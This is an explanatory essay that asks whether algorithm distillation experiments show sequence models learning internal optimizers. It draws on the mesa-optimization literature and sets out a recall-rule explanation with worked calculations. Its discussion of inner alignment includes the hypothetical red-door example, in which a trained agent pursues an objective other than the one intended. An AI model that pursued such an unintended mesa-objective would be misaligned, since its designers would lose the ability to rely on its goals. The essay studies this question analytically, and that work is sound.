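# Algorithm distillation as evidence that sequence models learn optimizers

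## What would it mean for a trained network to contain an optimizer?

Algorithm distillation trains a neural network on records of other programs learning. Researchers let a reinforcement learning program practise a task, from its first random attempts until it does well, and save all its observations, actions and rewards. They repeat this for many tasks, then train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the learning program's next action at every point in those records. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* and found that the trained network gets better at new tasks by trial and error, although its parameters no longer change.

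The finding bears on a hypothesis from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that training can produce a network that is an optimizer with an objective nobody gave it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. A network that keeps improving after training has stopped is an obvious candidate, but whether it qualifies depends on what counts as an optimizer and whether this kind of improvement requires one.

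### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents learn by trial and error. An agent is any program that picks actions, and its environment is whatever it acts on. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines most of the terms below. One small environment is enough to illustrate them.

Laskin and colleagues used Dark Room, a 9×9 grid with a goal hidden on one square. At each step the agent receives its own coordinates (its *observation*) and either moves one square left, right, up or down, or stays where it is. Its *reward* is 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. An *episode* lasts 20 steps, after which the agent restarts from the centre. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. (Many algorithms give later rewards less weight, and maximize Σ γᵗrₜ with γ between 0 and 1.) Each goal position defines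 a *task*, so the room gives a *task family* of 81 tasks that share the same rules and differ only in where the goal is hidden.

A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. If the agent had the goal's position, the best policy would be to walk there and stay. Without it, the agent has to *explore*, which means trying actions whose payoff is uncertain. An episode lasts 20 steps, so searching all 80 squares around the centre takes at least four episodes. An agent that kept no information from one episode to the next could not avoid searching the same squares again.

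Many algorithms also estimate *values*. The value of a square under a given policy is the expected return from there onwards. It equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next square: V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]. An algorithm can use this relation, the Bellman equation, to pass credit back from the goal to the squares leading to it.

In a *multi-armed bandit*, an agent has a limited number of pulls to spend on a set of levers, or arms, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. The agent has to balance trying uncertain arms against pulling the best arm so far. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* treats this as the simplest possible reinforcement learning problem because it has only a single state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) distinguishes bandits, where each decision brings one reward and the interaction ends,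 from the fuller problem, where actions change the state and the learner must work out which of them earned the reward. Working this out is called credit assignment, and a network that handles bandits well has not shown that it can do it.

### Learning with the weights fixed

An ordinary reinforcement learning program learns by changing its network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Selecting an action takes a forward pass, from input to output. Changing the weights usually also takes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that skip the backward pass at test time. These agents take in a record of their recent experience along with the current observation, and only that record changes.

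A transformer suits this arrangement because it can draw directly on any earlier part of its *context*, the sequence it receives as input. In algorithm distillation, the context holds observations, actions and rewards from several episodes, in the order they occurred. At each position, the network computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key from every position up to that one. It then averages a third set of vectors, called values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. The result is softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V, where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and D is the length of the vectors. A reward from sixty steps back can thus affect the present action directly. In Dark Room, a network with the same parameters can move differently depending on whether its context contains a reward at some square.

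Laskin and colleagues use the terms *in-weights learning* for learning by parameter updates and *in-context learning* for learning from the context alone. In-context reinforcement learning then means improving at a task through trial, error and reward while the weights stay fixed.

Moeini and colleagues use the term "in-context improvement" for the observation that performance rises as information about the task builds up in the context. To explain it, they hypothesize that the forward pass implements a reinforcement learning algorithm. For early systems that did well only on tasks close to their training tasks, they mention a more mundane possibility, that the network identifies which training tasks the current one resembles and acts as if it were facing one of those.

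In *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, Zewe reported that MIT researchers had found that networks similar to large language models can contain smaller linear models in their hidden layers and train them with simple learning algorithms. This shows that a forward pass can contain a learning algorithm, but not which networks use one.

The word "algorithm" can also mislead. Laskin and colleagues define an algorithm as a policy conditioned on a history long enough to span learning updates. Formally, it is a map from histories to probabilities over actions. This definition is sensible for copying learning behaviour into a network, but it is very permissive. A transformer whose actions depend in any way on earlier episodes implements an algorithm in this sense. Mesa-optimization is a claim about the network's internal computation, which this definition does not restrict.

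### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans, policies or the like for elements that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those that do well on a training criterion. A planning program is also an optimizer. A bottle cap is not, even though it keeps water in the bottle very reliably, because the person who designed it did the searching. On this view, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so good results alone cannot establish that it is one.

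The training process is the *base optimizer*, and its criterion is the *base objective*. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses to choose among options is its *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer.) "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the network as a whole and doesn't imply a separate agent inside it.

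Programmers write down the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion worked well enough in training. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective agree with the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from outer alignment, the problem of making the base objective agree with what the programmers want. In their toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An optimizer for reaching doors and an optimizer for reaching red things score equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the second will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

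An observer cannot infer an agent's mesa-objective from its behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, the *behavioural objective*, for the objective an observer would reconstruct from what a system does. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, although it does no optimization. In algorithm distillation, the base objective is to predict another program's actions accurately, and reward appears in the data but not in the training criterion. If a distilled network did search internally for actions with high reward, its mesa-objective would therefore differ from its base objective from the start.

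Why would training produce an optimizer in the first place? Often it would not. Simple rules suffice for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network gains nothing there by searching. For more varied environments Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Suppose an environment has N kinds of instance, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Building a network that can itself perform x bits of optimization costs f(x) of these, and the remainder goes into ready-made tuning, spread over all N instances. Each instance then gets

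(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. Training gains by moving work into the network for as long as one more bit of inner optimization costs fewer than N bits to build. The model makes what its inventors admit are questionable simplifying assumptions, and it leaves aside whether gradient descent can actually find such a network. It does give a reason to care how varied a task family is, and 81 goal squares is not very varied.

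Systems built to learn raise a further complication, because Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization, where optimization arises inside a model because it helps with the task, from meta-optimization, where producing an optimizer is the task. They still judged that, of all the work that existed then, research on learning to learn came closest to producing mesa-optimizers. One of their examples was RL², which trains a network by reinforcement learning across many tasks so that it can adapt within each. Algorithm distillation also aims to produce a network that adapts within each task, but trains it by imitation.

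Hubinger and colleagues conceded that it would be difficult to tell whether a given model was an optimizer, because the term had no general and precise definition and networks were hard to inspect. A later essay, *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, also finds the question very hard to answer for most networks.

### Search and control

The question is difficult partly because "optimization" covers two rather different activities, which Demski (2019) distinguishes in *Selection vs Control*. In selection, or search, a process generates candidates, gets feedback on each and finally outputs one. His standard example is simulated annealing, which repeatedly tries out variations on a solution. Bad candidates do no harm, since only the final output matters. In control, a process gets a single path through the world and every step counts, as with a heat-seeking missile, which cannot try several routes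 and then choose the best.

A controller doesn't have to search. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Plants do complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent representation of a target. A chess program is also a controller, because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. Demski objects that the 2019 definition admits the chess program but excludes everything simpler, including controllers powerful enough to be worth worrying about. He describes the distinction as two clusters without a formal boundary, and says he is still somewhat confused about it.

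Demski himself gives bandits as a borderline case. An agent tries arms, compares results and settles on one, which looks like search. He still classes the problem as control, because the agent receives the good or bad outcome of every pull. The same goes for Dark Room. An agent that visits squares until it finds the goal is, in a sense, searching, but the candidates are squares in the environment, and the environment supplies their scores. The 2019 definition requires the comparison to take place inside the network, and a controller that compares nothing internally could still improve from episode to episode.

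### Learning algorithm or very good model?

Demski later also distinguished a system that has acquired a general learning algorithm from one that has only acquired a very good conditional model of what tends to follow what. He illustrated this with a forecasting network whose weights no longer change, faced with weather that gets steadily less regular.

In the simplest climate, most days are sunny and rain always lasts two days. After the first wet day, the network forecasts a second. People wouldn't normally call this learning, just as they wouldn't say that a program playing Pong learns where the ball is.

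A network's forecasts can improve with more context even if it only uses a fixed table that maps the length of a wet spell to the probability of rain. When wet spells vary in length, so that rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely and sun makes sun more likely, a single wet day in the context improves the forecast for a wet spell. This begins to look like learning from one example. If the chance of rain also rises with every further wet day, performance on wet spells keeps improving as the context supplies more wet days, even though the weights are frozen.

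In the final case, the rules themselves change over time. For a while, wet and dry days alternate. Later, spells become more likely to end the longer they last, instead of less likely, or the weather repeats a pattern of two wet days and one dry. A short table no longer helps, and the network has to infer from recent days which pattern the weather is following.

The boundary between predicting and learning is hard to place, even in a simple case. Suppose the chance that rain follows rain is unknown but constant, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally common in training. If rain followed k of the last n wet days, the best forecast of rain after another wet day is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For eight out of ten, that is 0.75. A network that outputs this number can be accurately described as reporting a conditional probability from its training distribution, or as keeping a count and revising an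 estimate as data come in, which is what learning algorithms do.

Demski nonetheless thinks there is a meaningful difference, because a conditional model adapts to the kinds of regularity in its training data, while a general learning algorithm could also exploit other kinds. He also suggests that, past some level of complexity, learning one general way of adapting may be easier than learning every special case. If so, training on enough variety would push a network towards a general learning algorithm.

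A network's position at either end of this scale does not settle whether it is an optimizer in the 2019 sense. The formula above revises an estimate without generating or comparing any candidates. A network that ran gradient descent on a small internal model would be searching through that model's parameters, so it would fit the 2019 definition much better.

### Four explanations

These distinctions yield four accounts of how a network with fixed weights might improve at a task.

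- It follows a recall rule: explore until a reward appears in the context, then return to where it was received.
- It performs task inference. The network works out which member of a known task family it is facing, by something close to Bayesian inference, and acts accordingly.
- It carries out a learned update. Somewhere in the forward pass it revises values or a policy from rewards, as a reinforcement learning algorithm does.
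- It runs an internal search, generating candidate actions or plans and comparing them by an objective represented in the network. This is the account that fits the 2019 definition most directly.

A network might wander around Dark Room for two episodes, reach the goal in the third and walk straight back to it from the fourth onwards. Any of the four mechanisms could produce this behaviour. A recall rule would need only the location of the reward. Task inference would narrow down the 81 possible goals as the network visited empty squares. A learned update would raise the values of squares on the successful path, and internal search would compare routes before each move.

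A network can also perform like a known algorithm while choosing its actions differently. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied decision-pretrained transformers, which learn to predict the best action from a record of interactions. On bandits, their performance could closely track that of Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that draws one hypothesis in proportion to its probability and acts optimally for it. But the networks' action probabilities shifted when the researchers rearranged the record in ways that a Bayesian sampler would ignore, such as reordering the pulls. Even if the networks had passed this test, their mechanism would have remained unknown, because Chen and colleagues define a posterior sampler by its action probabilities alone and do not require the network to represent a posterior.

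## What did the algorithm distillation experiments do and find?

By 2022 researchers had already trained transformers to imitate reinforcement learning agents. Gato copied experts in many different environments, and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer played Atari games after training on recorded play. Neither improved at a new task by trial and error. Gato needed an expert demonstration in its context, and the Atari network needed further changes to its weights. Laskin and colleagues attributed this to the training data. Some networks were trained on recordings of experts that had already finished learning. Others were trained on recordings of agents that were still learning, but saw only a short stretch at a time (10 to 17 steps in one set of Atari experiments), in which an agent barely improves. Laskin and colleagues therefore recorded agents from their first attempts to mastery, and gave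 the transformer a context several episodes long.

The approach had a small precedent in *RL²* (2016), in which Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on bandit problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, a network trained by reinforcement learning scored 439 points on average, against 464 for the Gittins index, a Bayesian method designed for bandits. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when it was trained to copy recordings of the index's play instead. But the Gittins index is a fixed procedure for a problem with a single state, while algorithm distillation tries to copy programs that learn by adjusting neural network weights, on tasks where a good action may be rewarded only many steps later.

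### From learning histories to a loss

An agent that stores what it learns in its weights does not look like a function of its history. Yet its weights at any moment depend only on their random starting values and on what has happened since, so its next action does depend on its whole past. This is why the broad definition of an algorithm that Laskin and colleagues use also covers such agents. In symbols, the definition is

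P : H ∪ O → Δ(A)

where H is the set of histories, O the set of observations and Δ(A) the set of probability distributions over actions. A history hₜ lists every observation, action and reward up to step t: (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, oₜ, aₜ, rₜ). A network might therefore copy an algorithm by learning which actions follow which histories.

The data are N learning histories, the full records of a reinforcement learning program (the source algorithm) training from scratch on randomly drawn tasks. The transformer trains on random excerpts of c consecutive steps. (Whole histories would be too expensive, because the cost of attention grows with the square of the length.) At each step it assigns a probability to every possible action, and training minimizes

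L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

The outer sum runs over the N histories and the inner sum over the steps in each. At step t of history n, aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the action the source algorithm took, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the observation it had just received, and hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾ is everything before that observation, or as much of it as the excerpt holds. P_θ is the probability that the transformer, with weights θ, gave to that action. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident wrong predictions raise the loss the most. Guessing uniformly among Dark Room's five actions adds 1.61 per step. When the source algorithm made a mistake, the transformer lowers its loss by predicting that mistake.

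The transformer starts the test task with an empty context and receives no demonstrations. At each step, it samples an action from its own probabilities, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, and all three are added to the context. Once the context holds c steps, each new step replaces the oldest.

### Why prediction might require improvement

Laskin and colleagues argue that this loss forces the transformer to learn how to improve a policy. At any point in the middle of a learning history, the agent has learned from the earlier episodes, so its next actions come from a slightly better policy than the one those episodes show. A network that simply continued the behaviour in its context would lag behind the agent. To predict accurately, it has to infer the current policy from the context and work out how a little more learning would change it. They call the mapping from the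 current policy to the improved one a policy improvement operator.

At test time, the transformer's own actions fill the context. If it responds to the behaviour in its context with something slightly better, the better behaviour enters the context, and the next response is better again. Enough repetitions would take it from random wandering to competence. This only works if the context covers enough of the past for the improvement to be visible, so a transformer with a context much shorter than an episode should not learn at all.

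### Four environments with a hidden goal

Laskin and colleagues used a ten-armed bandit, whose odds they reversed for the test, and four other environments. Each of the four hides something that the agent can discover only through reward, so an agent can do well on its first attempt only by luck. Episodes are short enough for several to fit in the context. The researchers chose not to use Atari games because an episode can last thousands of steps and the screen often reveals the task.

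In Dark Room, a 9×9 grid, the agent earns a reward for every step it spends on the goal. An agent that already knew the location of a goal four squares away could collect about 16 rewards in a 20-step episode. A hard version uses a 17×17 grid and rewards the agent only once, for reaching the goal, so nearly all the rewards in its learning histories are zero.

Dark Key-to-Door is a 9×9 grid with an invisible key and an invisible door. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finding the key and, once it has the key, another 1 for reaching the door. The key and door can each be on any of the 81 squares, which makes 81² = 6,561 tasks. Each episode lasts 50 steps, and the agent starts on a random square.

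Watermaze is a three-dimensional environment modelled on a classic experiment in which rats search a pool for a submerged platform. The agent receives colour images of 72 by 96 pixels from its own viewpoint and can use patterns on the walls to orient itself. It chooses among eight actions and gets a reward of 1 if it finds the platform within 50 steps. The platform can be anywhere in a continuous space, so there are infinitely many tasks.

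### The source algorithms and the transformer

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), the source algorithm for the three grid environments. An A3C agent has a policy and an estimate of the value of each state. It acts for a few steps and compares the outcome with its estimate. Actions become more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. Many actors do this at once in separate copies of the environment, and all update the same weights.

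Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with 100 actors and collected 2,000 learning histories. For Watermaze, they used a version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest value. They ran it with 16 actors and collected 4,000 histories.

The transformer was tiny by the standards of language models, with four layers, four attention heads and embeddings of 64 numbers. It had roughly 1.1 million weights, not counting those that encode the inputs. To stop it from memorizing, the researchers hid 30% of the input at random during training, and 50% in the hard Dark Room. The hard room also required help with exploration, so they used label smoothing, which keeps a network from becoming fully certain of any one action. This improved the network's learning at test time. Deeper and wider transformers did better on Key-to-Door, though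 even the smallest learned something. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, also learned in context, but less well.

The researchers trained each model from five random seeds and tested each on 20 randomly drawn tasks, for 1,000 episodes per task in the grid environments and 160 in Watermaze.

### Comparisons with experts, RL² and the source

The distilled transformer improved during testing in all four environments. On Key-to-Door it came close to the best possible return, although its training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks. Laskin and colleagues describe the Key-to-Door test tasks as "mostly unseen", so some had probably appeared in training. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) avoided this problem when they reran the Dark Room experiment in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*. They held back a tenth of the goals from training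 and replaced A3C with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a related algorithm. The transformer still learned to reach goals absent from its training data.

Expert distillation uses the same network, the same loss and an equally long context, but it trains on agents that have already mastered their tasks. It mostly failed, with returns staying flat or falling in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze, and rising only slightly in Key-to-Door. An expert walks straight to the goal, so its recordings contain no searching, and the network has nothing to imitate when it does not know where the goal is. The essay *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* adds that rewards in such recordings are uninformative. If every episode ends in success, a network cannot learn to respond to failure. Key-to-Door returns rose slightly because episodes there start from random squares, so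 the agent sometimes begins right by the key.

Since the two methods share an architecture, a long context alone cannot produce the improvement, so the data must matter. It is less clear which feature of the data matters, because learning histories differ from expert recordings in containing both gradual progress and failures. Shuffling the episodes of a learning history would keep the failures but remove the progress, and the comparison with experts doesn't show how a network trained on shuffled histories would perform.

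Laskin and colleagues used RL² as an approximate upper bound on performance and trained it for a billion steps. Its recurrent network keeps its memory from one episode to the next and, unlike the distilled transformer, interacts with the environment throughout training. The transformer matched RL²'s final performance in the grid environments and came within 13% of it on Watermaze, a good result for a network trained only to imitate. On the grids, though, the tie probably shows little more than that both networks had solved the task, since an agent that has learned where to go has almost nothing left to improve.

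The source algorithm finished slightly ahead of the transformer, but it used a separate set of weights for each task, while the transformer used one set for all of them.

In Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues also tried starting the context with episodes from the source algorithm's training on held-out tasks, taken from stages ranging from nearly random to nearly expert. The expert-trained network roughly maintained the level of performance in its context. The network trained on learning histories improved on every starting policy until it was close to optimal, and got there sooner when the starting policy was better. Of all their experiments, this one comes closest to showing a policy improvement operator, because the context held a mediocre policy and the network produced a better one. But a mediocre policy in Dark Room still reaches the goal sometimes, and one rewarded step in the context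 is enough to reveal the goal's position.

### How long the context has to be

Laskin and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths. Learning first appeared when the context was about as long as one episode, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. (Their text places this experiment in Dark Room, but the figure caption says Key-to-Door.) A one-episode context may be enough for some learning because it still holds most of the previous episode when a new one begins. The results matched the prediction from the improvement argument, but any other way of using earlier episodes to find the goal would also need such a context.

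The context holds only a few episodes, while the test runs for 1,000. By the end, nearly everything the network has experienced is gone from its input, so it cannot accumulate evidence over hundreds of episodes. It can only maintain its progress through the recent behaviour still in its context. It goes to the goal in this episode because it went there in the last few.

Ma and colleagues used a Dark Room context of 80 steps, or four episodes. The PPO agent that generated their training data also happened to take 80 steps in each parallel copy of the environment between weight updates, so no excerpt could contain more than one policy change. If the transformer learned an improvement operator from these data, it did so from excerpts that each showed at most one improvement.

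Longer contexts help on some harder problems. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, applied the method to simulated robots, using a sequence model whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of its input. In one task, a two-legged "cheetah" had to discover the desired running speed. It learned only when the context held its whole learning history, thinned out by dropping episodes. On a simple reaching task, shorter contexts worked better. They conclude that the best length depends on the task's complexity. That seems plausible, but they tested only four tasks, and short contexts also did very well on a pushing task that they had designed to be hard to explore.

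### How many training tasks it takes

Laskin and colleagues varied the number of training tasks in Key-to-Door and tested every model on the same set of tasks for 300 episodes. The third column of the table below gives an estimate of how many of the 81 squares never held the key in training, assuming the training tasks were a random sample.

| Training tasks | Share of all 6,561 | Squares that never held the key | Learning on test tasks |
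|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 80 | none |
| 9 | 0.1% | 72 | none |
| 18 | 0.3% | 65 | none |
| 37 | 0.6% | 51 | weak |
| 75 | 1.1% | 32 | weak |
| 151 | 2.3% | 12 | weak |
| 1,212 | 18% | 0 | best |
| 2,424 | 37% | 0 | best |

A network trained on 18 tasks can do well in training by memorizing 18 routes, but those routes are useless when the key and door move. Memorizing is much harder with 1,212 tasks. Across that many tasks, though, every square holds the key and the door about 15 times each, so a "new" task is a new pairing of two familiar positions. Doing well on such tasks is real but modest generalization. The rerun by Ma and colleagues suggests that a transformer can also handle an unfamiliar position in Dark Room, at least when it has trained on nine tenths of the others.

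### Where the greater data efficiency comes from

Laskin and colleagues write in their abstract that the transformer learns a "more data-efficient" algorithm than the one that generated its training data. At test time, it reached high returns in far fewer steps than A3C or DQN. They explain the gain as a by-product of turning an algorithm with many parallel actors into one with a single actor, which is a more modest claim than saying the network discovered a better optimizer.

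In Dark Room, Ma and colleagues' PPO source runs 100 copies of the environment in parallel for 100,000 steps in total, so each copy runs for 1,000 steps, or 50 episodes. The source as a whole takes 5,000 episodes to reach its final level, but in the record of any one copy, the agent reaches it in 50, because the shared weights also benefit from the other 99 copies. Each weight update draws on 8,000 steps of experience, of which a single record contains 80. A transformer that reproduced one record at its original pace would therefore look a hundred times as efficient as the source without having improved on it. The record of a single A3C actor would also make the algorithm look more efficient than it is, since Mnih and colleagues found that A3C's training time falls roughly in proportion to the number of actors.

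At test time the transformer runs without the other 99 actors. It cannot be repeating the source algorithm's calculations exactly, because those used data that no single record contains. But it does have knowledge of the environment, because it has trained on thousands of histories from the same grid. A3C starts every task with random weights and has to learn even what its moves do. Duan and colleagues had already attributed the slowness of deep reinforcement learning largely to the lack of such prior knowledge.

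A second experiment removed the parallel actors. Laskin and colleagues trained A3C with one actor on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each, and kept only every tenth episode. Each resulting history had 200 episodes, with ten episodes of learning between one and the next. A network that predicts these histories well will improve by the same amount from one episode to the next, and the transformer learned much faster than A3C. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, attribute the gain to the same two causes, skipped learning steps and multiple actors.

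The experimenter can therefore choose the pace, within limits. Beaussant and Mounsif kept one episode in every four to ten, tuning the interval for each task. In-context learning becomes unstable if the interval is too long, while a very short one means that training takes more compute and the transformer may learn more slowly at test time.

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, controlled the pace of improvement without using a learning algorithm. They replaced some of a fixed policy's actions with random ones and gradually lowered the share of random actions from 100%, so the record looked like an agent getting better. On Key-to-Door, they varied the length of this artificial improvement from 200 to 10,000 episodes per task, and the transformer did best with 2,000. They suspect that faster schedules leave too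 little exploration to copy, and that slower ones make the improvement too faint to detect within a short context.

The efficiency comparison also counts only the steps taken at test time. Producing the single-actor histories took about 205 million steps (2,048 × 2,000 × 50), none of which are included in the transformer's total. This is a fair way to measure how fast a trained network adapts, but an uneven way to compare two optimizers.

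Son and colleagues argue that distilled models inherit the weaknesses of their source algorithms. A network that had found a better way to optimize should not have those weaknesses. Algorithms such as PPO are designed to change their policies in small steps, so they keep repeating poor actions for a while after finding something better, and a model that imitates them does the same. In the Key-to-Door experiments of Ma and colleagues, PPO learned poorly, which limited the transformers distilled from it. Two rival methods scored higher, but one needed the optimal actions for training and the other had to be given a target return.

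## Could a simple recall rule explain the improvement?

In his 2022 essay *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, Sam Marks pointed out that the tasks in the algorithm distillation paper were nearly identical to one another and much simpler than many readers had imagined. In Dark Room, only the goal's square changes from task to task, so a single successful episode in the context contains all the information the network needs. Marks argued that these readers had misunderstood the paper as describing a network that trained on records of agents learning various Atari games and then learned a new game by itself. Such a network would need a fairly general reinforcement learning algorithm inside it, and would look a lot like a mesa-optimizer.

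Marks suspected that the network follows a rule roughly like this: if an earlier episode ended in reward, walk to where the agent was at the time, and otherwise wander more or less at random. He allowed for a few refinements, such as trying another part of the room after a fruitless episode, but doubted that even together they would amount to a mesa-optimizer. His wording misses the case where an agent crosses the goal halfway through an episode and wanders off again, which also reveals the location. A slightly broader rule, returning to wherever any reward arrived, covers this case. Under either rule, the agent looks up a location and walks there without comparing options by an objective.

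### What the rule earns in Dark Room

Along one axis of the grid, the nine possible distances from the agent's starting square in the centre are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 20/9. With two axes, the mean walking distance to a goal is 40/9, or about 4.4 steps. An agent that reaches a goal d steps away and stays there collects 21 − d rewards in a 20-step episode, if the step on which it arrives counts. For a goal in the centre, it collects 20. Over all 81 goals this gives

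80 × 21 − 360 + 20 = 1,340

where 360 is the sum of the distances. The average is 1,340/81, or about 16.5 per episode. The full 20 is available only when the goal is in the centre or right next to it.

An agent told the goal's location would also average 16.5. No mechanism can therefore beat the recall rule once the goal is known, and a final score near 16.5 doesn't show whether the network uses that rule or something more sophisticated. Laskin and colleagues took the high return in Dark Room as a sign that the network had learned credit assignment, because it sees only single rewards and never the total for an episode. But the agent also sees its own coordinates, so a reward directly identifies the rewarded square, and the network doesn't have to work out which earlier moves deserve the credit.

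The rule specifies little about how to search for the goal, so any difference would have to show there. By a rough estimate, an agent that picks among the five actions at random finds a given square next to the centre in nearly half of all episodes, but a given corner in only one or two in a hundred. In the hard version of Dark Room, which has a 17×17 grid, walking to a corner takes 16 of the 20 steps, and even a perfectly methodical search of the 288 squares other than the centre would take at least 15 episodes. Random moves would rarely reach the outer squares of this grid, so the rule needs an addition, perhaps a habit of heading in one direction for most of an episode, which is still much simpler than planning.

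### Smooth averages from sudden jumps

Laskin and colleagues averaged each published learning curve over 100 runs, so a curve could rise gradually even if every run jumped once from nothing to the maximum, at different times. The gradual rise looks more like a learner improving its policy, but it doesn't rule out an agent that stumbles on a goal and remembers it.

Suppose that an agent following the recall rule has a one in ten chance of finding the goal in any episode, and earns 16.5 in every episode after that. Leaving out the few rewards it collects in the episode of discovery, the average develops like this:

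| Episode | Runs that already know the goal | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 34% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 61% | 10.1 |
| 20 | 86% | 14.3 |
| 40 | 98% | 16.3 |

In episode 10, about six runs in ten earned 16.5 on average and the rest earned nothing. No run ever earned the overall mean of 10.1. Real goals also differ in how hard they are to find. This would stretch the curve further, because goals near the centre would produce a quick rise and goals in the corners would produce a long tail.

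The averages for the networks of Laskin and colleagues are consistent with both a simple recall rule and a learned optimizer, so single runs would be more informative. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) counted how often their agent visited each square of a 10×10 Dark Room, for three separate goals. The agent tried to visit every square at least once, and when it found the goal it stopped exploring and repeated what had worked. A recall rule produces the same pattern, although this agent isn't a plain distilled transformer, because it also draws on a searchable store of its past experience. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) shows separate curves for 24 test gridworlds, and its evidence is less clear. Learning was unstable at times, whereas under a simple recall rule performance would jump and then stay level. The curves also leave out every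 environment in which the network never saw a reward, so they cannot show how long an unlucky search lasts.

### Expert distillation and context length

The recall rule easily explains why expert distillation fails, where the data contain no failed attempts to learn from. Marks guessed that a network trained this way picks a goal position familiar from training and walks there repeatedly, whatever the rewards. This fits the flat curves, since in Dark Room it would earn about 0.25 per episode on average, nearly all of it from the one time in 81 that the guess is right.

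This explanation fits the experiment with half-trained prompts less well. In that experiment, the expert-trained network roughly maintained the level of performance in its context, so it must have been using the context somehow. It probably continued the routes it saw, whether or not they were rewarded. If so, the difference would be that the network trained on learning histories had learned to prefer the rewarded routes.

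Learning histories meet the conditions for the recall rule, since they contain both failures and successes and the goal stays fixed within each history. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, warns that histories from unchanging tasks may teach a model to keep relying on older behaviour that earned high returns, without teaching it to detect change. A recall rule is an extreme case of this reliance, and nothing in the training data would penalize it.

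The rule also easily explains the context results, and it suggests why two to four episodes work better than one. With a one-episode context, a single failed episode pushes the goal's location out of the network's input. If the agent misses a known goal once in ten episodes, it will have to search again about every ten episodes. With a four-episode context, it loses the location only after four misses in a row, which happens about once in 10,000 tries. Key-to-Door is harder still because the key gives a reward only once. If the agent picked up the key on step 8 of a 50-step episode, a 50-step context loses that reward around step 8 of the next episode, possibly before the agent has reached the key again.

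Marks made context length part of his case in the comments under his essay. One reader had asked how the results should change anyone's view of what transformers can learn from trial and error, and suggested that some algorithm distillation might be happening even if a simpler explanation was possible. Marks replied that a network can learn in context only from what is still in the context. A few episodes are enough when one success shows how to play perfectly, but far too few in a large environment with random outcomes, where an agent has to estimate how often things happen. He wrote that he would have predicted these results because the tasks seemed chosen to suit small contexts, which they openly were.

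### Half-trained prompts and gradual improvement

The recall rule explains why the transformer improved faster when its context began with episodes from better agents, since those episodes are more likely to contain a reward, but it doesn't explain gradual progress. For example, a half-trained agent that reaches the goal in three episodes out of ten would earn at most about 5 per episode. Four of its episodes would contain at least one success 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), so a network following only the recall rule would earn about 12.6 on average in its first episode.

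Training does not favour such an abrupt rule either. An agent that has just found the goal for the first time still moves almost at random, and the transformer's loss depends on predicting those clumsy moves. Suppose two of the five actions lead towards the goal, and the network gives them a probability of 0.45 each and splits the remaining 0.1 among the other three. If the agent is in fact choosing at random, the average loss is

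−(0.4 ln 0.45 + 0.6 ln 0.033) ≈ 2.4

per step, against 1.6 for a network that simply gives all five actions the same probability. A good predictor has to judge how competent the agent in its context is, as well as where the goal lies.

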